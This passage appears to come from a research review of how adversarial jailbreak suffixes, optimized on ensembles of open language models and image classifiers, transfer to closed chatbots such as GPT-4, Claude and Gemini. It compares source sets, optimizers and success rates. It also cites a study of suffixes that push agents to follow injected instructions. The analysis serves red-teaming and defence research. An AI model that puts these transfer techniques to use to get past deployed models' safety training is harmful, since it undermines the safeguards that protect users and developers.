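Both values are plausible for language models, at least on ordinary tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But models that make the same mistakes on these tasks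 are not necessarily vulnerable to the same suffix, so these figures cannot be used as estimates of r for an attack.

Transfer also depends on the target, so it can be good even when the effective number, N_eff, is low. Let q be the correlation, across many suffixes, between each source model's loss and the target's. The correlation between the average source loss and the target's loss is then q√N_eff, which indicates how well success on the sources predicts success on the target.

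| Sources with each other (r) | Sources with target (q) | One source | Four sources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Extra source models help most when all the models differ from one another. If all the models are similar, one source is nearly enough. If the sources resemble each other but not the target, adding more sources like them provides almost no benefit. These numbers, too, are only illustrative, and they may be optimistic because the search selects extreme suffixes, and correlations that hold across typical suffixes may not hold for those.

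### Whether the assumptions hold for text

Open language models are not independent draws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models from one public leaderboard on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither.

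An attacker therefore cannot ensure independence by choosing models with different names. On another leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family have more correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than across them.

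Dependence makes extra models less valuable, but a target from outside the population is a more serious problem. If the target comes from a different population Q, its expected loss is

$$L_Q(s) = L_P(s) + \big(L_Q(s) - L_P(s)\big)$$

More source models from P can bring the first part close to its minimum, but they don't systematically reduce the difference in brackets. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), a study of image attacks, likewise treats source and target as separate domains and includes the discrepancy between them in its analysis. Yao and colleagues can extend their bound to models with different architectures, but only by assuming that source and target come from the same distribution, such as that of all models with low error.

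Assuming that the target comes from the same population as the source models is a strong assumption for a closed chatbot. Its developer may have used safety training that no open model has had, and a filter in front of it is not drawn from any population of language models. If the developer has trained the model to resist published suffixes, the target also depends on the attack. Even a target from the same population may resist, because a suffix with a low average loss can still fail completely on some models.

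The remaining assumption is that the attacker finds the best attack on the source models. Liu and colleagues' proof relies on small, continuous changes, which do not exist for tokens. The bound for a finite number of strings survives this, but it too has to allow for an imperfect search. If s′ is the suffix the search returns, ŝ the best one on the sources and s* the best one on the population, then

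$$L_P(s') - L_P(s^*) \le 2\max_s |L_P(s) - L_E(s)| + \big(L_E(s') - L_E(\hat{s})\big)$$

The term in brackets, the search's shortfall on its own source models, is probably substantial, given how widely Ben-Tov and colleagues' single-request suffixes varied in strength. Adding models may also increase it. Liu and colleagues found that when they averaged many image classifiers' gradients, the gradients could cancel out until the attack stopped improving, and they needed special optimizers to avoid this. Each added model also makes every search step take more compute, so an extra source model can improve the sample and still produce a worse suffix.

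### Which conclusions survive

For text, the theory supports a qualitative prediction, but not the 1/√N and 1/N rates or any guarantee about a particular closed model. If the search works equally well on a small and a large ensemble, the larger one should give better average transfer to models from the same population, with diminishing returns. A new source model should help more when it differs from the existing ones in ways that the target shares. An unusual model may add little if it has nothing in common with the target either.

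In theory, success on the source models is also an unreliable measure of transfer, because the attacker chose the suffix for that success. This holds whether or not the models are independent. An experiment therefore has to test the suffix on models that played no part in the search. To separate the effect of variety among the source models from the effect of their number, the experiment should replace one of several related source models with an unrelated one, keep the number of models fixed, and check that the search does equally well on both sets.

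## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers had been attacking several image classifiers at once for about seven years before Zou and colleagues did the same with chat models. An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. A suffix search is closer to a targeted attack, because it pushes every model towards one particular opening for its reply.

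### One source against four

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested attacks on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Three were ResNets of different sizes, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly and picked a wrong target label for each, far in meaning from the true one. They first attacked each classifier separately and tested the altered pictures on the other four. Then they attacked four classifiers together and tested the results on the fifth, leaving out each classifier in turn.

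The table gives the share of pictures on which the attack worked. The single-source columns use whichever source did best against that target.

| Target | Any wrong label, one source | Any wrong label, four sources | Chosen label, one source | Chosen label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
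| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Non-targeted attacks hardly needed an ensemble to transfer. Targeted attacks optimized against one model almost never made another model give the target label, but those optimized against four did so on a substantial minority of pictures. The four-model targeted attack also changed the pictures more, by about 30 units per pixel value compared with 23, on a scale of 0 to 255. But larger changes had not helped single-model attacks transfer their target labels, so the size of the change doesn't explain the gain.

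The four-source attack succeeded most often against the ResNets, and when a ResNet was the target, two of the four sources were other ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related models among their sources and resisted the attack better. Relatedness probably explains part of this difference, though five targets are too few to be sure. The joint attack was also less successful on its own sources, which assigned the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of the pictures, compared with 100% when a source was attacked alone.

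The team then tried Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose models, training data and list of labels they did not know. Most of the non-targeted pictures fooled it, whether they were made with one source model or four. Of 100 targeted pictures made with VGG-16 alone, 57 received labels unrelated to their real content, but only 2 received labels close to the chosen one. With four source models, the figures were 76 and 18. People judged the closeness by eye. The four-source pictures were again more heavily altered, so the comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. Still, the attack transferred to a system that the team had no reason to think was a copy of any source model.

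The geometry of the classifiers suggests why untargeted attacks transfer so much better than targeted ones. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that different models' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, but that the boundaries around the correct label lined up well. A picture pushed across that boundary on one model therefore tends to cross it on the others. A targeted attack also has to land in the target label's small region on every model, and the regions beyond the boundary differ from model to model.

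### How to combine the models

The 2016 attack averaged the probabilities that the source models gave to the chosen label. An attacker can instead average the models' losses, as the text method does, or their logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared all three in non-targeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, holding out each classifier in turn and using the other three as sources. With Inception v3 held out, attacks built on the best single source succeeded against it on 69.8% of 1,000 images. Attacks built on all three sources succeeded on 81.9% with averaged losses, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 87.9% with averaged logits.

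The order was the same for most of the other targets, and averaging logits always came first. Averaging logits gained 18 to 22 percentage points over the best single source, and averaging losses gained 10 to 16. The comparisons are fairly clean because the limit on pixel changes and the number of steps stayed the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest that Dong's team won, argues that logits preserve more detail about each model's output.

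Averaging logits may not always work better than averaging losses. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, found that averaging losses did as well or better in targeted attacks with 20 source models. Attacks on text often have to average losses anyway, because logits from models with different vocabularies don't line up.

The optimizer mattered about as much as the ensemble. Dong and colleagues used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Without momentum, the success rate of the three-source attack with averaged logits fell from 87.9% to 72.1% on Inception v3, barely better than the rate for one source with momentum.

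The common-weakness method, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, changes the optimizer more radically. It looks for a flat region of the loss that is also close to each source model's own best attack. Instead of averaging the sources' outputs, it takes a small step for each source in turn, then moves the image in the overall direction of those steps. The paper argues that averaging lets the other sources outweigh the one that resembles the target. The six sources were five ResNets and one vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. Taking the sources one at a time raised success against another transformer by nearly 30 points.

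They also tested adversarial patches, pasted digitally onto pictures to hide people from object detectors. A patch has to work on many pictures, so it is the nearest image counterpart of a universal suffix. Average accuracy on the six detectors not used as sources was 54.9 with a patch made on one source, 41.1 with a patch made on the other, and 37.4 with a patch made on both by averaging their losses. Choosing the better source therefore helped more than adding the other. The common-weakness method lowered accuracy to 12.4 with the same two sources.

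A later benchmark did not reproduce the common-weakness method's advantage. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested eight ensemble methods on the same four source models, all convolutional networks like the ResNets. Against four vision transformers, plain averaging succeeded on an average of 54.4% of images and the common-weakness method on 39.7%. One possible reason is that none of the sources was a transformer, so averaging could not dilute the influence of a source similar to the targets. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend adaptive weights over equal ones, but in their results most of the adaptive methods did no better than plain averaging.

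In the same benchmark, an ordinary attack on ResNet-50 alone succeeded on 22.8% of images against the four transformers, and using four sources more than doubled that rate. Fine-tuning the single ResNet-50 with a method designed to improve transfer before attacking it raised the rate to 82.0%, which shows that improving one source can help more than adding three others.

### The logarithmic law

None of these experiments used enough sources to show how the benefit grows. Chuan Liu and colleagues, whose convergence theorem appeared in the theory above, went up to 64. They collected classifiers of many designs, drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and made targeted attacks on 100 images with five chosen labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. They tested the pictures on seven other classifiers. If T is the number of source models, the success rates roughly followed

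$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so C is the success rate with one source. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C also varied with the chosen label and other details of the attack.

Under a logarithmic law, every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If one source succeeds on 20% of images and each doubling adds 10 points, two sources reach 30%, four reach 40% and 64 reach 80%. The second model adds as much as the last 32 combined, which add about a third of a point each. The attacker therefore needs exponentially many models for steady gains, although the paper describes success as converging exponentially.

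The law cannot hold indefinitely, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the example, it would have to break down after 256 models. For non-targeted attacks, Chuan Liu and colleagues had to limit the pixel changes to a quarter of their usual size, because otherwise the success rate reached 100% too soon for them to measure a slope.

At small T, the measured rates varied widely depending on which models were drawn. Comparing one source with one set of four sources can therefore give almost any result, and only an average over many draws shows the trend. Even the fitted lines typically differed from the measured rates by 5 or 6 points.

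The trend is convincing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of source models. A larger random draw is also more varied and more likely to contain a model close to the target. The amount of optimization grew too, because the attack changes the picture once for each source at every step, so with 64 sources it made 64 times as many small changes as with one. All the source and target classifiers were also trained on ImageNet, so every target was related to the sources in the sense used here.

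*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of model variety from that of model number. It compared ensembles built from four, six and eight different networks on 17 targets, and every attack it tested improved with more networks. One attack used several saved versions of each network and always had 28 models in total, so its improvement must have come from having more kinds of network.

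### When gradients cancel

Large ensembles have a problem of their own. Suppose each of N source models has a gradient of length 1, and the average cosine between pairs of them is c. The squared length of their average is

$$\lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (N-1)\,c}{N}$$

The variance of an average of correlated losses has the same expression. If the gradients are at right angles, as Yanpei Liu and colleagues found, c is zero and the average has length 1/√N, which is one eighth for 64 models. A step along the average then helps against each model only an eighth as much as a step of the same length chosen for that model alone. If the gradients conflict slightly, so that c is negative, the average can be zero.

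Chuan Liu and colleagues saw the cancellation described above when using the standard momentum optimizer on ensembles of up to 30 models. Other optimizers got higher success rates from the same kind of ensemble, which is better evidence that the search failed than the vanishing gradient alone. The average gradient is also zero when a search has reached its best compromise.

The success rate followed the logarithmic line with either of two remedies. One corrects the individual gradients so that they vary less from model to model, and the other, the common-weakness method, favours directions common to the models. With the standard optimizer, the success rate still rose with T but was lower. Cancellation may also explain why the common-weakness method worked well here but gave disappointing results in the benchmark with four sources, where there was less cancellation to correct.

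### Defended and commercial models

Adding undefended classifiers to the ensemble also helped against defended ones. Chuan Liu and colleagues used 64 sources, none with a defense, and tested their attacks on two classifiers trained on attacked images and four defenses that clean up a picture before classifying it. Scaling up the ensemble raised success by more than 20% on the two trained classifiers, by more than 30% on DiffPure, which cleans pictures with an image-generating model, and by more than 70% on one denoiser. In earlier tests by Dong and colleagues, attacks built on six sources, including two defended models, fooled the remaining defended model on only 23% to 40% of images.

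Commercial multimodal models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, are a harder test of transfer. To attack these models, Chuan Liu and colleagues switched to 12 CLIP image encoders as sources. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and their encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The attack changes a picture until its numbers resemble those of another picture, such as one of a cat. The targets included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and success again rose roughly with log T.

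The success rate above 90% on GPT-4o reported in the abstract depends on the conditions. The following rates are for GPT-4o under the looser of two scoring rules, which counts a description as a success if it mentions the chosen object.

| Chosen label | Smaller pixel changes | Larger pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |

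The larger limit allows each pixel value to change by twice as much as the smaller one. Under the stricter rule, a success also doesn't count if the description mentions noise or poor image quality. With that rule and the smaller limit, the success rate was above 30% for most labels. The rate for "car" stayed near 50% or below on all nine multimodal models, even under the most favourable conditions.

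*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Three attack methods that used the same three CLIP encoders and the same limit on pixel changes succeeded on an average of 36.2%, 44.0% and 77.1% of images. Two other methods, which used four and five encoders, reached 65.5% and 64.6%. At these ensemble sizes, the choice of method matters more than adding one or two encoders.

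These results are impressive, but their relevance to suffixes is limited for two reasons. Outsiders don't know how the commercial models' image encoders were made, and if they resemble CLIP, the target models are related to the source models. The attacks also only have to make a model describe the wrong object, which it isn't trained to refuse. When researchers optimized images to make multimodal models comply with harmful requests, the images mostly failed to transfer.

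### Adjusting the ensemble to the target

An equal-weight average may be a poor mixture for any particular target. Cai and colleagues tested this by adjusting the weights for each target. Their attack starts with equal weights, tries the picture on the target, and then raises or lowers one source's weight at a time based on the target's output. Only the first attempt is transfer in the sense used here, because the later ones use feedback from the target.

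Targeted attacks on 100 images used ensembles of 4, 10 and 20 classifiers, and the larger ensembles did better. With VGG-19 as the target and 20 sources, the first attempt succeeded on 54% of images, and at least one of up to 50 attempts succeeded on 96%. The sources were evidently enough to fool VGG-19 on nearly every image, although weighting them equally often failed. Part of the rise comes from making more attempts. Two of the 20 sources were also closely related to VGG-19.

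The attack was less successful against a classifier that resembled fewer of the source models. Cai and colleagues saved the sequence of adversarial images they had made while attacking VGG-19 and tried them on six other classifiers. The attack succeeded against five of them on nearly all images. The sixth, a large vision transformer, gave the chosen label for 18% of images on the first attempt and for 63% after they tried the whole sequence. Only one of the 20 source models was a vision transformer.

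Making one image took 2.4 seconds with 4 sources, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20. Cai and colleagues list the need for a diverse ensemble as a limitation of their method. They don't consider it serious for image classification, where a single software library offered 56 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, but they warn that it could be for other tasks.

### What changes with text

Language models differ from image classifiers, starting with the input. A color picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values that an attacker can adjust in tiny amounts, so there is often a compromise that works against two models even when their gradients conflict. A 20-token suffix has only 20 positions, and at each one the search either swaps the token or keeps it. The remedies for gradient conflict depend on small steps that have no direct equivalent for tokens. But GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token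 swaps, then picks the one with the lowest actual loss, so conflicting gradients should make the shortlist worse without stopping the search altogether.

Attacks on image classifiers and language models also have different goals. ImageNet classifiers all choose from the same 1,000 labels, so checking for success only requires comparing two labels. A suffix has to change a whole answer, and the model may agree in its first sentence but then refuse or produce nonsense. Non-targeted image attacks transfer easily, but they only have to cause an error, and a merely wrong answer is useless to a suffix attacker. The suffix attacker's task is still slightly less strict than a targeted image attack, which must produce one specific label out of 1,000, because many different answers would be acceptable. The transfer rates of either kind of image attack therefore cannot be applied to text.

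The largest practical difference is the number of source models available. An image attacker can use 64 classifiers of many designs and spend seconds on each picture. Zou and colleagues had only four closely related chat models, and each one slowed every step of the search. If suffixes also followed a logarithmic law, going from one source to four would bring only a third of the gain of going from one to 64. Four sources would also be in the range where success depends most on which models the attacker picks.

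## Text experiments that vary the source models

Adding a model to a source ensemble makes the ensemble larger, usually makes it more varied, and introduces a particular model that may be an unusually good or bad source on its own. If size matters most, an attacker can add any model that is easy to run. If diversity matters most, the new model must differ from the others. If the choice of model matters most, one well-chosen source may work better than four ordinary ones. Experiments on text have mostly used two to four source models, and few were designed to separate these effects.

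### Vicuna with and without Guanaco

Zou and colleagues optimized some suffixes on two Vicuna models and others on those two plus two Guanaco models. They then tested both kinds on five commercial models, using 388 requests.

| Target | No suffix | Two Vicunas | Two Vicunas and two Guanacos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% |
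| Claude-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% |

The comparison unfairly favors the Vicuna column, because Zou and colleagues ran the Vicuna search twice and report the better of the two suffixes, whereas the last column comes from a single suffix. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the better of two suffixes would score about 5.6 points above a typical one, enough to explain the whole drop on GPT-4. The real variation may be smaller. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran GCG three times on Llama 2 in *Breadth Beats Depth*, and the standard deviations on seven other models were only 0.3 to 3.8 points. For one of the modified searches they tried, however, the standard deviation reached 31 points on one target.

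With 388 requests, two equally good suffixes could easily differ by 6 points depending on which requests were chosen, so the changes on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 may be due to chance. The gain on GPT-3.5 is larger than 6 points, and successes on Claude-1 rose from 10 to 146. But these gains come from a single suffix, and a second four-model search might have produced one that almost always failed on Claude-1, as both Vicuna suffixes did.

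The comparison also changes the number, diversity and identity of the source models at the same time. The larger ensemble had twice as many models, the Guanaco models were trained on different conversations, and each step of the search took about twice as much computation. All four models descended from LLaMA, so the larger ensemble was only slightly more varied. The table also has no suffix optimized on a single model, so it compares two source models with four, but not one with two.

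The 86.6% success rate that Zou and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 counts an attack as successful if any of four strings works: the two Vicuna suffixes, the four-model suffix, or a long string that joins all three. Because the rate combines both source sets, it cannot be credited to either one. An earlier passage of the paper attributes success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4 to optimization on the two Vicuna models, but the better Vicuna suffix achieved only 34.3% and 34.5%.

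Zou and colleagues also compared source models by their training data. Their suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT led them to propose a test with models trained on the outputs of other chatbots, such as Claude. The suffix optimized on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, to a group of black-box models than suffixes from the other source sets. This suggests that the choice of source models matters. But an average over all the targets does not show whether these sources helped most against Claude, as they would if the suspicion were correct.

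Later attacks achieved high transfer rates with Vicuna-7B as the only source. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used a different optimizer and succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. Its test set also included the 25 requests used in the search. *SlotGCG* (2026), which changes where the optimized tokens go in the prompt, reports rates comparable to or above the 2023 ones on the same 388 requests. A high transfer rate is therefore not in itself evidence that a source ensemble helped. Extra sources may still help, since both attacks also changed the optimization.

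### Nine source sets

Nurlanov and colleagues used a gradient-free search that can combine models with different tokenizers, so they could vary the source models more freely. They tested suffixes optimized on four single models, three pairs and two triples against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Sources | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
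| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

#### Number

The source ensembles cover every combination of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. Averaging over the combinations of each size gives each model equal weight, so the averages come close to isolating the effect of the number of source models.

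| Sources drawn from Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63.4% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Two | 75.6% | 13.0% | 38.2% |
| Three | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |

Adding another of these three models as a source always raised success on both GPT-3.5 and Gemini, whichever ones the attacker started with. On GPT-3.5, the second model added 12 points and the third added 7. These gains roughly fit a logarithmic law, though three ensemble sizes are far too few to establish one. Success on GPT-4 did not clearly rise.

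Some of the gain on GPT-3.5 and Gemini may have other causes. Searches on several models could run for up to two thirds more steps than searches on one, and each step took more work. Nurlanov and colleagues also used the source models to discard suffixes that failed, then sent up to 20 of the remaining suffixes per request to the target and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. More source models may therefore have filtered the suffixes better, or produced a more varied set, without making any single suffix transfer better. When they attacked Llama 2 directly, allowing only one attempt lowered success only from 80% to 78%. Repeated attempts could matter more on a target where each suffix is less likely to work.

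#### Llama 3 and GPT-4

In Nurlanov and colleagues' experiments, optimizing on Vicuna and Qwen together gave a 12.2% success rate on GPT-4. Adding Llama 2 as a third model made no difference, and the rate rose to 22.0% only when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2. They attribute the rise to adding models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 3, and take it as confirmation that optimizing across tokenizers drives transfer.

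That replacement made the ensemble more varied, because Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer and Llama 3 has its own. But success rose only on GPT-4. It fell from 82.9% to 61.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 51.2% to 41.5% on Gemini, so added variety can't explain all three changes. The simplest reading is that Llama 3 was a better third source for GPT-4 and a worse one for the other two targets.

Even the rise on GPT-4, from 12.2% to 22.0%, could easily be chance. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, which implies 41 test requests, so successes rose from 5 to 9, with 95% confidence intervals of about 5–26% and 12–37%. On GPT-3.5, successes fell from 34 to 25 after the replacement, with intervals of about 69–91% and 46–74%. The evidence that Llama 3 hurt transfer to GPT-3.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped transfer to GPT-4.

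The paper's main results table presents figures from two three-model ensembles as the results of one transfer attack. The 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 51.2% for Gemini come from the ensemble with Llama 2, and the 22.0% for GPT-4 comes from the one with Llama 3. An attacker would need to know in advance which ensemble to use for each target to count on all three results.

#### Diversity

A test of diversity should keep the number of models fixed, and preferably the added model too. Vicuna allows this comparison because it was added both to Llama 2, from which this version was fine-tuned, and to Qwen, an unrelated model. Adding it to Llama 2 raised the number of successes from 28 to 29 on GPT-3.5 and from 13 to 14 on Gemini. Adding it to Qwen raised the number from 29 to 32 on GPT-3.5 and from 9 to 14 on Gemini. Optimizing on Vicuna alone produced only two successes on Gemini, so even a weak source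 seems to have helped when paired with a dissimilar model.

This pattern matches the theory's prediction for correlated sources and is the ablation's best evidence that diversity helps, but that evidence is very weak. The two pairings differ by two requests on GPT-3.5 and four on Gemini, and Qwen had more room for improvement on Gemini than Llama 2 did. Running the same searches on several hundred requests, with several random seeds for each source set, would show whether the pattern is real.

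### Whether tokenizers split the suffix alike

Nurlanov and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixed ensembles to a suffix's consistency, the share of its tokens that stays the same from one model's tokenizer to another's. Consistency averaged 84.0% for jointly optimized suffixes and 81.1% for single-model ones, over all pairs of six tokenizers in both directions.

The paper contrasts the 84.0% with an average overlap of only 49.0% between the models' whole vocabularies. But suffixes from a single model already reach 81.1%, so a joint search can account for only 2.9 points of the difference.

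Most of that small difference comes from Baichuan2's tokenizer. Without it, the averages are 88.9% for joint suffixes and 87.9% for single-model ones. Baichuan2 was neither a source in any of the nine sets nor one of the three commercial targets, so its tokenizer cannot explain why suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 or Gemini. Between Llama 2's tokenizer and the one that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, joint suffixes were slightly less consistent than single-model ones in one direction (84% against 86%) and slightly more consistent in the other (81% against 79%).

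Tokenization could still affect transfer. To test this, researchers would have to check whether, among suffixes from the same source models, those with more consistent tokenization transfer better.

### Newer ablations

The commercial models in both comparisons of source sets have since been retired. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ablation on newer models, but with a different kind of attack. The attack edits readable templates that surround a request, searching for edits that lower a score computed from a source model's internal activations. This score normally rises when a request is harmful. With several source models, the search uses their average score. The table shows results for every combination of three of its source models. Llama-3.1-8B, a target, is also a source in some rows, and success on it in those rows is not transfer.

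| Sources | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 41% | 67% (source) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 32% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1 + GPT-OSS | 68% | 57% | 65% (source) |
| Llama-3.1 + Gemma-3 | 54% | 44% | 61% (source) |
| GPT-OSS + Gemma-3 | 61% | 37% | 57% |
| All three | 29% | 14% | 31% (source) |

Adding a second source model helped in some pairs but not in others. Adding GPT-OSS to Llama-3.1 gained 15 points on Qwen3.6 and 16 on DeepSeek, while adding Gemma-3 gained only 1 and 3. Both added models come from a different developer than Llama, so an attacker could not have decided between them by choosing unrelated models. Adding Gemma-3 to GPT-OSS gained 14 points on Qwen3.6 but none on DeepSeek, so Gemma-3 was not a poor addition in every case. The whole-number percentages suggest that each rate is based on 100 requests,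 in which case differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance.

The triple did far worse than any of the pairs, and its result on Llama-3.1 suggests that the search itself failed, not just the transfer to other models. Llama-3.1 was one of the triple's sources, yet the template succeeded there on only 31% of requests, against 67% for the template made on Llama-3.1 alone. Xu and colleagues allowed the triple more than twice as many search steps as the pairs, but they saw the joint score fluctuate and the models' gradients point in less consistent directions. The experiment is good evidence that a third source can spoil a gradient-guided search, but it cannot show how well a properly optimized three-source template would transfer. Nurlanov and colleagues' triples, found without gradients, did not collapse in this way.

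*CCJA* (2025), which optimizes readable text placed before the request, found a smaller drop in success on most of its source models. Success on Mistral fell from 95.6% when it was the only source to 94.1% with Vicuna added and 93.3% with Llama 3 added as well. On Llama 3, the three-model attack succeeded on 62.9% of requests, compared with 80.5% for an attack optimized on Llama 3 alone. Adding models therefore reduced success most on the model that was hardest to break, which is a known weakness of averaging losses.

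Adding closely related source models seems to help little after the second. In *One Leak Away* (2025), the target was a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on one dataset, and the sources were one, two or three versions fine-tuned on other datasets. Adding sources improved transfer moderately overall, but the third contributed only a little. The models differed only in their fine-tuning data, so the experiment tests the effect of variety within a family, not transfer to targets outside it.

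An attacker can also combine suffixes from several source models after optimization. Rajput and colleagues (*SALSA*, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes, each optimized on one of three models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, to produce similar ones. The generated suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, where a request counted as a success if any of the sampled suffixes worked. The attacks used for comparison relied on Llama 2 alone but also worked differently, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using three families. Rajput and colleagues leave the effect of the mix to future work.

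### Which model is the source

The clearest way to test how the choice of source model affects transfer is to keep the attack method fixed and change its single source model. Xiao and colleagues optimized the same attacks on Llama 2 and on Yi-1.5, a model from another developer, and tested them on 200 requests. With GCG, the average success rate across the seven target models was 52.5% when the source was Llama 2 and 43.1% when it was Yi-1.5.

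Llama 2 looks like the better source, but its average and Yi's cover different targets, because each model was also a target for the other's string. The string made on Llama 2 worked on 49.8% of requests to Yi, and the one made on Yi worked on 6.5% of requests to Llama 2. On the six targets they shared, the averages were about 53% for Llama 2 and 49% for Yi. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual single long search with many short ones, Yi did better on those six, at 71% to Llama 2's 66%, so the better source can evidently depend on the search method.

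According to the caption for the Yi results, the standard deviations are placeholders, so the size of the random variation is unknown. The prompts also included instructions for how the model should begin its answer, so the optimized string was not solely responsible for the success rates.

Several studies nevertheless suggest that models that are hard to break make good sources. *CCJA* found that prompts optimized on Llama 2 or Llama 3 were at most 5% less successful on Mistral and Vicuna than direct attacks on those models. Prompts optimized on the easier models typically lost about 20% of their success on the harder ones. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes optimized on Llama-3-8B transferred better to other architectures than suffixes from the two other sources tested.

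The targets explain part of this asymmetry. Mistral and Vicuna are vulnerable to many kinds of attack, so strings from almost any source should do well on them. It is fairer to compare strings from easy and hard sources on the same third model, and Nurlanov and colleagues' single-source results for that comparison are mixed. Llama 2, the hardest of their models for GCG to break apart from Llama 3, was the best source for Gemini. But Qwen was the best source for GPT-3.5, where strings from Llama 3 did no better than those from the easily broken Vicuna.

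Choosing the source model most similar to the target does not reliably improve transfer either. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that within a model family, GCG suffixes transferred better between models with more similar internal representations, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but across families the correlation was −0.34.

Suffixes optimized on a single source model rarely work on some recent commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes on Qwen3-4B to make AI agents follow instructions hidden in the material they read. A universal suffix succeeded in 47.5% of tests on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but in only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment did not include a source ensemble, so it does not show whether adding an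 unrelated source model would have raised those rates.

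## Tests on models unlike the sources

In most comparisons of source sets, researchers tested the suffixes on a few commercial models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. A suffix may fail on such a model because the model has too little in common with the sources, or because it resists almost any suffix, even one optimized directly on it. Researchers can tell these cases apart on open models by also optimizing a suffix directly on the target.

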